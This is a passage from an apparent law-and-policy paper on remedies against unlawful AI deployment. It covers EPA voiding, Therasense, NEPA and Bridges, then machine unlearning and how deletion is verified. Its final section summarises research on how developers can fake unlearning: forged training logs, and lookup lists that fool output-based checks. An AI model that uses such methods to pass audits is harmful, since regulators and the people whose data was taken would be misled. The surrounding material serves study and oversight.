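EPA's rules partly separate fraud from lesser faults. Under *40 CFR 86.1850-01*, suspending or revoking a certificate only stops the manufacturer from selling vehicles it still has. Fraud can make the certificate void from the start, so vehicles already on the road never had a valid one. Another EPA rule allows voiding from the start only if the manufacturer knowingly submitted false information or committed fraud, and the deception contributed substantially to the approval. But some EPA rules also allow voiding when a company merely fails to keep records or send reports.

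Voiding often came late. The EPA's letter to American Lifan, a motorcycle importer, is dated October 2013, but some of the voided certificates covered 2006 models. Owners can still ride the motorcycles, since the agency acts only against the companies that made or imported them. This protects innocent customers better than an order to delete an AI model would.

The EPA published only 11 void letters between 2010 and 2022, and most went to small importers. None went to Volkswagen, which admitted in 2015 that it had fitted diesel cars with software to cheat emissions tests. American authorities made it pay billions of dollars in penalties and buy back cars. Voiding may be most useful against importers with too little money to pay a large fine, but the EPA's list cannot show whether voiding made them more honest, because nobody knows how many false applications the agency missed.

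### Patents and the fear of leaving something out

U.S. patent applicants must tell the Patent and Trademark Office about earlier inventions they know of that could affect its decision. If the patent's owner later sues a competitor for infringement, the competitor can argue that the applicant deceived the office, which lawyers call inequitable conduct. If the court agrees, the patent becomes unenforceable.

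The leading case is *Therasense, Inc. v. Becton, Dickinson and Company* (2011), decided by the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals. Deception about one claim makes every claim in the patent unenforceable, and can make related patents unenforceable too. The judges repeated a colleague's description of this remedy as the "atomic bomb" of patent law.

In the 1980s the court made inequitable conduct easier to prove because it wanted applicants to disclose more. It sometimes accepted negligence as proof of an intent to deceive. An applicant who left out a document therefore risked the whole patent, while including it took almost no effort.

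Lawyers responded by sending the office far more than it could use. One submission contained 900 references, with no indication of which mattered most. The court concluded that the volume of documents made the important ones harder to find and added to the office's backlog.

Accused infringers also had good reason to allege deception, because the allegation let them demand internal documents and could remove the owner's patent lawyer from the case. The court cited an estimate that 80% of infringement suits included such an allegation.

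The evidence for these claims is weaker than the court's language suggests. The 80% estimate comes from a position paper that a committee of patent lawyers published in 1988, and the examples of excessive disclosure come from briefs filed in the case. The court also ruled in 1988 that gross negligence does not by itself prove intent. Excessive disclosure continued, and the court inferred that it also had to narrow which omissions count. But perhaps lawyers will always send extra documents when doing so takes so little effort.

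*Therasense* was a dispute over a blood-sugar test strip made by Abbott. In 1997 Abbott told the U.S. patent office that experts reading one of Abbott's earlier patents would have thought a protective membrane was necessary for testing whole blood. It had previously told the European Patent Office that the membrane was optional. Abbott did not show the American examiner its European statements, and the trial judge held the resulting patent unenforceable.

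The Federal Circuit set that ruling aside and made inequitable conduct harder to prove. A competitor must now show that the applicant knew about the information, knew it was important and deliberately withheld it to deceive the office. The competitor must also show that the office would have refused the claim if it had known, unless the misconduct was egregious, such as filing a plainly false affidavit. Four judges dissented, and the National Law Review reports that they thought the new test conflicted with precedent and with the office's own rule.

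When the case returned to the trial judge, he applied the stricter test and in 2012 again found inequitable conduct. Courts can therefore still catch deliberate concealment under the stricter test.

If courts voided AI results whenever an assessment omitted a risk, deployers would have a reason to list every risk they could think of. A judge could then receive an assessment with 900 risks in no particular order. The *Therasense* test and the harmless-error rule in *Shinseki v. Sanders* would weaken that incentive, but they would also protect many deployers that had never tested their systems.

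### Environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires American federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. If the effects may be significant, the agency must write an environmental impact statement. Opponents can sue if the statement is inadequate. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) describes vacatur, which cancels the agency's action, as the "ordinary" remedy.

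Under NEPA, an agency loses fairly little by being honest about harm. It may approve a damaging project as long as it has properly considered the damage, so reporting a bad effect puts the approval at less risk than omitting it. Article 27 of the AI Act similarly requires an assessment but sets no level of risk at which the deployer must stop. The drawback is that an agency or deployer may report harm honestly and then proceed without changing anything.

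Agencies also have a reason to write long statements. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2017)* (2019) found that final statements averaged 669 pages without appendices, with a median of 445. Under federal rules at the time, statements were normally supposed to be under 150 pages, or under 300 for unusually complex projects. Only a quarter of the final statements were 300 pages or shorter.

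Critics blame the courts for the length of environmental impact statements. In a passage that appears on Mondaq, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that intrusive rulings had led "litigation-averse agencies" to take more time and prepare longer statements. The Council, a White House office that oversees NEPA, listed possible lawsuits as one influence on length, along with project complexity and differences between agencies, but did not measure how much each contributed.

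Other figures suggest that the courts are less important. According to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), the median time to complete a statement fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024. Judges could cancel approvals throughout that period, so the threat of voiding did not stop agencies from working faster. About 99% of NEPA reviews use shorter procedures, and the Center for Progressive Reform finds that environmental review is rarely the main cause of a project's delay. Long statements are still a burden for the large, disputed projects that need them.

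The Supreme Court tried to reduce that burden in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil from north-eastern Utah. The board's statement ran to more than 3,600 pages, according to the opinion, which is reproduced in part in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*. An appeals court still cancelled the approval because the board had not said enough about extra oil drilling in Utah and refining on the Gulf Coast. More than three years after the approval, construction had not begun.

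SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* records an 8–0 vote to reverse the appeals court. The justices told courts to defer to agencies on what an environmental impact statement should cover. They also said a defective statement does not necessarily justify cancelling an approval unless there is reason to think a fuller one might have led the agency to reject the project. The *Therasense* test similarly requires that the omission matter to the outcome.

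Agencies have since won most of their cases. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) reports a success rate above 80% across 44 decisions. *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, reports that agencies won 71% of their federal appeals court cases in 2025 as a whole, and 92% of the small number decided after *Seven County*.

These rates are weak evidence about honesty, because most of the rulings concern reviews that agencies prepared under older rules. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program (2025) warns that agencies might now shorten reviews so much that they miss important effects and attract more lawsuits.

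Even before *Seven County*, courts did not always cancel approvals. Danko and colleagues describe three appeals from early 2025 about the proper remedy, and the court did not vacate the agency's action in any of them. In one, a judge pointed out that immediate cancellation would have left the people who won the case worse off than if they had never sued.

A late review can also help an agency keep what it approved. Two years after the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management sold offshore leases, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found the bureau's environmental review defective. The bureau prepared another environmental statement while the judge was considering the remedy, and the judge sent the matter back to the bureau without canceling the sale. An agency that expects this outcome has less reason to do the review properly the first time.

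Agencies can still lose in court for leaving something out of an assessment. The Forest Service lost cases over two logging projects because it concluded that they would not significantly affect grizzly bear habitat before it had decided where to build dozens of miles of roads. In Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews*, one lawyer said that a challenge can survive if an agency completely omits something demonstrably relevant. An AI assessment with no test results for the software in use would have a similar gap.

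### *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*

In a 2020 case about live facial recognition in and around Cardiff, the UK Court of Appeal found South Wales Police's data protection assessment deficient but did not void anything. Rowe's *Facial recognition judgement* reports an estimate that the force may have scanned 500,000 people since 2017.

The assessment in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020) was more than a token document, and the Court of Appeal rejected some of the criticism of it. The assessment explained how the system worked, acknowledged that people might find it intrusive, and stated openly that the force intended to process as many faces as possible. But it assumed that the deployments complied with the right to privacy. The court found that they did not, because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The assessment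 had therefore failed to deal with the risks properly.

Like the force, the two judges in the lower court mistakenly thought the deployments were lawful. A rule that voided the results of every deficient assessment would have punished the force for that legal mistake.

The force's breach of its equality duty was closer to carelessness. It had not properly considered whether its software might make more mistakes with women or people from ethnic minorities, although nobody alleged that it did. The judges said the duty was "not a question of ticking boxes" and that a public body without the relevant information must obtain it.

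The Court of Appeal's *Order* (2020) declares that the force broke privacy, data protection and equality law. It does not require the force to delete anything or pay damages, and each side paid its own legal costs. The Court of Appeal noted that both sides had agreed a declaration was the only remedy required, so *Bridges* does not show that judges would refuse a stronger one.

A declaration can still influence other police forces by making the law clearer. Essex Police later addressed bias in its own equality assessment, but did so by repeating its supplier's figure. This is only one force, but it suggests that a court can get police to address bias in their assessments without testing for it themselves.

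### Rewarding candour

A safe harbour can reduce the penalty for honesty by protecting organisations that report their own mistakes. Since 2000 the EPA has offered to waive the punitive part of civil penalties for companies that find a violation themselves, report it within 21 days and correct it, normally within 60. The agency can still collect whatever the company gained by breaking the law.

Congress created a safe harbour for patents a few months after *Therasense*. A patent owner can ask the patent office to consider information it did not have when it granted the patent. If the owner completes this process before suing a competitor for infringement, the competitor generally cannot use the earlier omission to make the patent unenforceable.

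Both schemes require the organisation to come forward early. Otherwise, the insurer could hide its pricing fault and confess only when a regulator asked for its files.

A safe harbour for AI assessments could bar courts from voiding a system's results because of a fault that the deployer had recorded and repaired. In the insurer's case, this would remove the extra €20 million that a frank description of the fault might cost. The safe harbour should not cover a fault that the deployer recorded and then ignored. Otherwise the insurer could admit in its assessment that it overcharged older customers and keep overcharging them.

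The deployer also needs an affordable way to correct the fault. If the insurer had to switch off its whole system for three months during the repair, it would lose €25 million in profit. Reporting the fault would then cost it €37 million, compared with €27 million for hiding it. A regulator could instead let the insurer keep using the system for younger customers and meanwhile price older customers' policies by hand.

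Institute for Progress' *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* describes a more generous proposal for environmental reviews. A court that found a violation could do no more than give the agency 180 days to correct it, while the project continued. Critics objected that courts would no longer be able to hold agencies accountable, even in extreme cases. The proposal would also treat a small technical error the same as a complete failure to study the environment.

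Graded consequences would avoid that problem. For AI assessments, they could work like this:

- A deployer with no assessment has to stop until it completes one, and pays a fine.
- A deployer with a careless assessment gets a fixed period to correct it. A court annuls only the decisions that the error could have affected.
- A deployer that knowingly hid a defect loses the results from the start.

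Under this scheme, South Wales Police would have had to correct its data protection assessment, but would not have lost every match. *Remedial Restraint in Administrative Law* similarly argues against automatically invalidating agency actions. It discusses the concern that leniency might make agencies less careful, but suggests that a strict rule's benefits probably don't justify its drawbacks.

Reserving the harshest penalty for knowing falsehoods makes it hard to impose, because intent is hard to prove. Under *Therasense*, intent to deceive must be the single most reasonable explanation of the evidence. A superintendent who copied another police force's assessment could say he thought the two systems were similar enough.

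A better form would make that excuse harder to believe. It could require the software version, the test date, the cameras used, the number of faces, the error rates and the signature of the person responsible. An officer who had never tested the system would have to leave these boxes empty or invent the answers. The regulator would know from empty boxes that there had been no test, and could prove invented answers false much more easily than a general statement that the risk of bias was low.

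Somebody would still have to compare the answers with the test records. Article 27 does not require the authority that receives an assessment to do so.

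## What unlearning can and cannot remove

Removing data from a trained model is much harder than the routine work of comparing a deployer's answers with its test records. A developer can easily delete a photograph from a folder, but the model trained on it contains no matching file. Each photograph slightly changed the model's weights during training, and every later change built on the earlier ones.

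Machine unlearning tries to reverse this. Removing only the unlawful data's influence is one of the milder alternatives to deletion in Wilf-Townsend's test.

### A model retrained without the data

The standard for unlearning is a model that the developer retrains from scratch without the data. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, give the usual definitions. Let S be the whole training set, F the part that the model must forget, and R the rest. A is the training procedure, so A(S) is the original model and A(R) is a retrained one. U is the unlearning procedure, which starts from the original model. Unlearning is exact if:

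U(A(S), F) has the same probability distribution as A(R)

The definition refers to probabilities because training involves chance. A computer processes the photographs in random order, for example, so two training runs on the same data produce different weights. Exact unlearning is as likely as retraining to produce any given model.

Approximate unlearning allows a small difference. For every set O of possible models, both of these must hold:

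Pr[U(A(S), F) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(R) ∈ O] + δ

Pr[A(R) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U(A(S), F) ∈ O] + δ

The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small extra gap. Suppose 20% of retrained models would recognise a certain man's face. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.001, between 18.0% and 22.2% of unlearned models may recognise him. If ε and δ are both zero, unlearning is exact.

For simple models, such as linear regression, fast methods provably meet the approximate standard. For large neural networks, methods with such proofs tend to make the model less accurate or require the developer to train it differently from the start.

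Even a proven unlearning method can remove only a certain number of records before the model's errors exceed a set limit. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (Suriyakumar and Wilson, 2022) discusses this number, called the model's deletion capacity. An order that covers much of the training data could exceed it.

They also prove that the approximate unlearning methods published by then fail if the developer used the data to choose the model's settings. Developers often train several versions with different settings and keep the one that performs best. If unlawful records influenced that choice, removing them from the chosen model does not undo the choice.

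### SISA training

The best-known exact method is SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, tested it on 250,000 shopping records, among other data, with 20 shards of 50 slices each. It works like this:

1. The developer divides the records at random into 20 shards of 12,500. Each record goes into only one shard.
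2. It divides each shard into 50 slices of 250 records.
3. It trains a separate model on each shard. Training begins with the first slice and adds the others one at a time, and the developer saves a copy of the model before each addition.
4. When a user asks for a prediction, all 20 models vote and the majority wins.
5. To delete a record from slice 30 of shard 7, the developer takes the copy of model 7 that it saved before adding slice 30, and trains it again from there without the record. The other 19 models never saw the record, so they stay as they are.

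Deleting one record therefore requires retraining on at most 5% of the data, and slicing can reduce that work by up to a third on average. In the shopping test, processing eight deletions this way was 4.63 times as fast as retraining on all the data, and the model lost less than two percentage points of accuracy.

SISA did worse on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. It processed 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining, and its top-five accuracy (how often the right category is among the model's five highest-ranked) fell by 19 percentage points. Accuracy fell because each of the 20 models was trained on too few examples of each category. Starting from a model already trained on public images can recover most of this accuracy. In a test of this approach with 10 shards, accuracy fell by less than one point.

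The savings also shrink quickly as deletions spread across the shards. If a developer deletes K records at random from N records in S shards, and processes them together, the expected number of records it must retrain on is:

N × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

For 250,000 records in 20 shards, the formula gives these results, before any saving from slices:

| Records deleted | Records to retrain on | Share of the original data |
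|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,499 | 5% |
| 8 | 84,137 | 34% |
| 60 | 238,422 | 95% |
| 250 | 249,750 | 99.9% |

The last row applies to most violations. Even if only 0.1% of the records are unlawful and scattered at random, every shard will almost certainly contain some, so the developer has to retrain all 20 models. The violations behind past deletion orders, such as those against Everalbum and Alipay, involved far more data than that.

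A developer can avoid full retraining if it keeps doubtful data together. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping records whose owners are likely to withdraw them, for instance by country. If Clarifai had put all of OkCupid's photographs into one shard, it could have removed them by discarding one model out of 20. This makes an order easy to carry out, but it also lets a developer use data it suspects is unlawful and prepare to remove it easily if a regulator finds out.

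SISA's guarantee also depends on people choosing which records to delete without regard to what the model has revealed. In *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) broke the guarantee in experiments on three datasets of small images by choosing deletions after seeing the model's predictions. Those predictions depend partly on which record went into which shard, so the surviving models can differ from those that retraining from scratch would produce. A deletion order prompted by complaints about what a model disclosed could have the same flaw. Adding a little random noise to the published predictions defeated the attacks in these experiments.

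Developers also have to adopt SISA before training begins. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can apply it to a model that is already trained, such as Meta's Llama 3 405B.

### Adjusting a finished language model

For large language models, researchers have therefore concentrated on changing the finished model. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make a text less likely instead of more likely. Developers usually combine it with normal training on other text, so that the model doesn't lose its ability to write.

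Another method, RMU, pushes the numbers that pass between a model's layers in a random direction when the model processes text on the forbidden subject. It keeps them close to their original values for all other text. A third approach trains the model to say it does not know the answer.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. The developer wants the model to assign the deleted text the same probability as a model retrained without it would, but has no retrained model to compare with, and the right probability differs from one text to another. Stopping too early leaves traces of the text in the model, while going too far makes the probability abnormally low, which reveals that the text was once in the training data.

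Georgiev and colleagues avoid this problem by predicting what a retrained model would output and then training the original model to match those predictions. On two image datasets, their method came close to the results of full retraining with a small fraction of the compute.

### What the tests measure

Three tests have dominated research on language models, and each defines forgetting differently.

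- *TOFU* (2024) uses biographies of invented authors. According to *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025), there are 200 authors with 20 questions each, and a model has to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Since the authors do not exist, researchers can easily train a comparison model that has never heard of them.
- *MUSE* (2024) uses real text, taken from Harry Potter books and BBC news. It checks whether the model can still recite the text or answer questions about it, and whether an observer could tell that the text was in the training data. It also measures how useful the model remains and how well the method copes with large or repeated deletions.
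- Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, test for hazardous knowledge. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes about 3,700 questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. They are multiple-choice, so a model that has forgotten the subject should do no better than guessing.

TOFU and MUSE are closer than WMDP to what a data-based order requires, because they test whether a model has unlearned particular texts. WMDP tests for an ability, which a model may have learned from thousands of harmless documents.

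All three judge the model mainly by its answers. A model can pass because it no longer has the information or because it has learned to withhold it. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *K-Bench* that tests of this kind count a refusal to answer as forgetting.

### Knowledge that came back

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model or only hides them. For one dataset, they made a model unlearn the years of twentieth-century events, then retrained it on 628 of these facts and tested it on 157 others. Knowing the year of one event does not help in guessing the year of another, so a model that had lost the facts should have failed the test.

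The retrained models regained at least 88% of their original accuracy, which means most of the information had stayed in the weights. This held for gradient ascent, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers, as long as unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other abilities.

Deeb and Roger also found signs that facts are easier to remove if a model learned them in a short additional round of training. Models learn about TOFU's invented authors that way, so good results on TOFU may not carry over to data in the original training set.

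Unlearned text can return even when nobody is trying to recover it. Many users compress a model by rounding its weights to fewer possible values, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that compression to 4 bits per weight, which leaves 16 possible values, tended to bring the knowledge back, while compression to 8 bits mostly did not.

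Compression can undo unlearning because unlearning changes the weights very little. Suppose it moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.53. If compression rounds to the nearest 0.1, both become 0.5 and the change disappears. *QUAIL* (2026) found that more than 99.9% of weights rounded to the same value before and after unlearning.

### Stronger methods

By 2026 researchers had unlearning methods that held up much better when models were compressed. *KUDA* (2026) reports that deleted knowledge did not consistently return at 8 or 4 bits on MUSE and WMDP, although the 4-bit models were somewhat less useful. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also kept recitation of the deleted text low, but on MUSE's news articles, 4-bit compression raised the recitation score from about 1 to 6 out of 100 and the score for answering questions about the articles from about 19 to 29.

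Unlearning is also getting faster. *GROM* (2026) changes the weights in one step, without repeated rounds of training. On the news articles, it scored close to a retrained model on MUSE's measure of whether an observer can detect the deleted text. Two older methods scored much further from it.

Making unlearning withstand further training is harder. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English one until their outputs were almost identical, so it appeared to have forgotten Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean text, the originally bilingual one relearned the language much faster than the other learned it.

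This result is a reason for caution about any method that measures success by matching a retrained model's outputs, including the one in *Attribute-to-Delete*, because a model can behave exactly as if it had never seen the data and still retain much of what it learned from it.

The same experiment pointed to a remedy. When the researchers trained a new model, with random weights, to imitate the English one, it was about as slow to learn Korean as the English model itself. A new model copies what its teacher does and does not inherit the hidden knowledge. Their full method has three steps:

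1. The developer applies an ordinary unlearning method, which hides the knowledge.
2. It damages the model by mixing random noise into all the weights.
3. It repairs the damaged model by training it to imitate the undamaged one from step 1.

More noise removes more of the hidden knowledge, but the repair then takes more compute. In tests on small models, the strongest setting produced models that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% as much compute. With a larger model on WMDP, the method again slowed relearning but lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by almost five points.

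Filtering data before training has the strongest results. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents about dangerous biology. A keyword search flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a small AI model then selected which to discard. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about dangerous biology, more than ten times as much as models made safe after training. They showed no loss of other abilities.

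A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. Companies face a similar problem when they connect a model to their own files. Yu and colleagues tested whether AI agents, which can search databases and use other software, would reveal personal details of invented people. In one case, a filter removed a man's date of birth from the agent's answer, but the date was still visible in the search results the agent had retrieved. When the details were in the prompt or a searchable database, agents revealed them in 22–86% of queries, and tests like TOFU and MUSE would have detected no leak.

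Unlearning cannot prevent such leaks, because it changes only the model's weights. To prevent them, the company has to delete the entry from the database. This is easy, but an order that mentions only the model would not require it.

Yu and colleagues also tested 20 published methods on details stored in the weights, where unlearning ought to work, but none demonstrably removed the details. The base models had roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. The best method varied by model, so a regulator could not approve a method from a list and expect it to work on every model.

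### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues argue that research on unlearning has confused two goals. Removal takes away the influence of particular training data on the model's weights, while suppression makes the model less likely to produce a certain kind of output. A developer can achieve either one without the other.

A filter would suppress the song lyrics in the Munich case without removing them from the model, and it may need a copy of the lyrics to detect them.

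Removing data from a model's training set does not always stop the model from producing what the data contained. The image generator CommonCanvas learned only from pictures with Creative Commons licences, which excluded Disney's own images of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw him, because people had shared holiday photographs in which he appears. Similarly, a developer might remove a woman's medical records and retrain the model. If someone then enters her age, address and symptoms, the model may still correctly infer her illness from what it learned about similar patients.

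Deciding what to remove is also hard. A man who wants his photographs taken out of a training set may appear in the background of other people's. Taking out everything that could help a model draw Spiderman might mean removing comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue. Bogen and colleagues therefore recommend that courts and regulators ask for reasonable efforts rather than a perfect result.

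### Which orders unlearning could satisfy

Unlearning is best suited to data-based deletion, which aims to remove the influence of particular data. If a company's only fault was using photographs without consent, retraining the model without them corrects that fault, even if the new model can still guess things about the people pictured.

Under the FTC's usual "in whole or in part" wording, a developer could keep a retrained model and any SISA models whose shards held no unlawful records, but not a model it had merely adjusted, because that model began as the unlawful one. The noise-and-repair method has a similar problem. The repaired model learns from a teacher trained on the unlawful data, so it may keep abilities that the data helped to create. To accept either adjustment or noise-and-repair, a regulator would have to word the order differently.

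Unlearning rarely suits cases where deletion is ordered because of how a model was used. Rite Aid's false matches, for example, did not come from particular photographs that its supplier could have removed. Unlearning might help if a model is dangerous because it has learned something specific, such as how to make a virus more infectious. Even then, it is uncertain how much would have to be removed, since a model can derive the formulas of some poisons from school chemistry.

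Some use-based orders can be met by suppression alone. In a 2019 case about Google, the EU's Court of Justice required the company to hide certain search results from users in the EU, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. A similar order could require a developer to stop its chatbot from disclosing someone's address. It would leave the model in place, so it would be closer to an injunction than to voiding.

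Unlearning cannot carry out an order to exclude or delete past outputs. If a court excludes a face match, the match is already in the police file, and changing the software will not remove it. Annulled decisions likewise stay in an agency's records until officials cancel them. Changing the software could also hurt a defendant who wants an expert to repeat the face search with the original version.

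Unlearning also does not help when the violation is a missing or copied assessment. The police force in the earlier example could remove every photograph from its supplier's model and still not know how often the system makes mistakes.

### Why cheaper unlearning deters less

Cheap and effective unlearning would make data-based orders easier to carry out. It would also make voiding a weaker deterrent, because voiding deters only through what the violator loses, and the violator would lose less.

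Suppose a developer spends €100 million training a model that will earn €500 million. Checking beforehand that the training data is lawful would cost €2 million. If the developer skips the check, there is a 5% chance that a regulator finds unlawful data and orders a remedy. For simplicity, assume that the unlawful data adds almost nothing to the model's value and that the developer loses no profit while complying with the remedy.

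| What the developer must do | Cost if caught | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the model without replacing it | €500m | €25m |
| Retrain from scratch | €100m | €5m |
| Unlearn, add noise and repair, at 70% of the cost of retraining | €70m | €3.5m |
| Retrain one shard of 20 | €5m | €0.25m |
| Adjust the finished model | €0.1m | €5,000 |

The check is worth paying for only if removal would cost more than €40 million. The first three remedies would cost more than that, and the two cheapest would cost far less.

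The incentive is weaker still if the unlawful data is valuable. Suppose it adds €20 million to what the model earns. An honest developer pays €2 million for the check and forgoes the €20 million. A dishonest one skips the check and keeps the €20 million unless the regulator catches it. If unlearning were free and perfect, being caught would cost the dishonest developer only that €20 million, so it would end up €2 million ahead of the honest one even if it were certain to be caught.

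Perfect unlearning would therefore achieve the aim of disgorgement, at least for future earnings, and for that reason it would deter very little. Deleting a model deters because it takes away more value than the unlawful data added, and Wilf-Townsend criticises this excess. If a court replaces deletion with precise removal, the remedy becomes fairer to the developer and its customers, but the developer loses most of its reason to check its data.

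One reply is that regulators would order removal more often if it did less damage. Courts hesitate to destroy a model that hospitals use, but would hesitate much less to order one shard retrained. But with the €5 million remedy, the chance of an order would have to rise from 5% to 40% before the check paid for itself. With the €0.1 million remedy, the check would not cover its cost even if detection were certain.

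For now, the problem is limited because methods that reliably remove knowledge from language models cost nearly as much as retraining, while filtering the training data beforehand is cheap. At the rates in *Deep Ignorance* and *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a developer with a €100 million training bill would pay less than €1 million to filter its data, but €60–80 million to remove the knowledge later. However, the filter in *Deep Ignorance* selected texts by subject. Software can recognise a text about viruses, but it cannot tell from a photograph whether the person in it agreed to its use.

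The worst outcome would be for courts to accept cheap unlearning methods before they work. The developer would spend almost nothing, and anyone who retrained the model could still recover the data from its weights.

A legislature can keep the benefits of cheap removal by adding a fine as the deterrent. Removal would still protect the people whose data the developer used. In the example with one shard, a fine of €35 million would bring the total cost of being caught to the €40 million needed for deterrence. Cheap unlearning would therefore weaken the FTC's orders, which often come without a fine, more than orders from a European regulator that can fine a company under the GDPR.

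## Checking that a model or its data is gone

A removal order, even one backed by a fine, gives a developer little reason to comply if nobody can tell whether it has. If the developer claims to have unlearned certain data from a model it still uses, the regulator can at least examine that model, but if it claims to have destroyed the whole model, there should be nothing left to examine.

### Different data, same model

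Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that examining a model cannot prove that the developer has unlearned anything. During training, the computer takes a small batch of examples, works out how each one would change the weights, and applies the average change. Different batches can produce the same average. For example, if one photograph would raise a weight by 0.3 and another by 0.1, the computer raises it by 0.2. Two other photographs that would raise it by 0.25 and 0.15 would produce the same increase, so the new weight does not reveal which pair the computer used.

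A real model has so many weights that an exact match is unlikely, but large batches make a close match easy to find. If the examples come at random from the same source, the probability that a batch's average change differs from the expected change by more than d is at most:

V / (b × d²)

Here b is the number of examples in the batch, and V measures how much the changes vary from one example to another. If V/d² is 100, a batch of 1,000 examples has at most a 10% chance of missing the expected change by more than d, and a batch of 10,000 has at most a 1% chance. Two batches that both fall within d of the expected change are within 2d of each other.

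The developer could also give the regulator a training log, which lists the batch of data used at each step and includes copies of the model saved along the way. The regulator could then repeat some of the steps and compare the results with the saved copies, allowing for small differences in how computers round numbers.

Thudi and colleagues showed how to forge such a log. For each training step that used a forbidden photograph, the developer draws many random batches without it and records the one whose result is closest to that of the original step. The model doesn't change, but the photograph no longer appears in the log. In tests on a small network that reads handwritten digits, the forged steps came within about a millionth of the real ones when the batches were large. The researchers concluded that an auditor can check only the procedure a developer followed, and that neither the finished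 weights nor a log is enough to prove the data is gone.

Later work has made forgery look harder. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, found that existing forgeries leave errors often several orders of magnitude larger than normal rounding differences. A regulator who reruns the steps with a strict tolerance would therefore catch these forgeries. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds that a randomly chosen example will almost never pass for a deleted one unless someone has engineered it. But the regulator still needs the log, the saved models and the training data, and many developers may not have kept them all.

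Examining the model can still reveal that a removal failed. If a model outputs three pages of a novel that the developer says it removed, the removal has failed, unless those pages also appeared in another text the developer was allowed to use.

### Testing the model's answers

An outsider can usually check only the model's answers. In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024), Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that dishonest developers could pass both main types of verification while keeping the information they claimed to have removed. According to the survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), verification is difficult partly because the developer controls the whole training process and can adjust the final model to pass the test.

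Some ways to fake deletion are very simple. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) describes a developer that leaves its image classifier unchanged but keeps a list of the pictures it was supposed to remove. When someone submits a picture on the list, the system answers as if it had never seen the picture. This trick and a similar one deceived tests of the model's answers about 97% of the time.

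Zhou and colleagues propose that an examiner run the original and unlearned models on the removed pictures and on similar pictures that the developer was allowed to keep. If the models' internal numbers differ much more on the removed pictures than on the kept ones, the developer has probably altered the model as it claimed. The method was 95–99% accurate on average in their experiments with image classifiers.

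This method needs the original model, so a regulator that orders the original destroyed too early can't use the method to check the replacement. The method also detects only a change in how the model processes the pictures, which doesn't prove that the information is gone. The bilingual model that seemed to have forgotten Korean had changed too, yet it relearned the language quickly.

### Auditing the procedure

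If the regulator has to check the procedure, it needs evidence that the developer ran the training it describes. One source is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the private data behind it. A developer could use one to show that it retrained without certain records while keeping the rest of its data secret. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies such proofs to unlearning, with defences against two known ways of forging a log.

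These proofs are still far too slow for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a fairly small image model. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take nearly three years.

Their own method lets a developer prove only how well a finished language model predicts texts chosen by an auditor. The developer first commits to a set of weights in a way that would expose any later change, and the auditor then chooses the texts. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. An auditor could choose the removed texts, since unusually good predictions suggest that the model has memorised them. The proof prevents the developer from swapping in a cleaner model for the audit, but it does not show which data went into the model.

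Secure hardware is a faster option. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner cannot read or alter, then sign a statement of what they ran, which is called attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how attestation can cover a main processor, several graphics chips and the connections between them.

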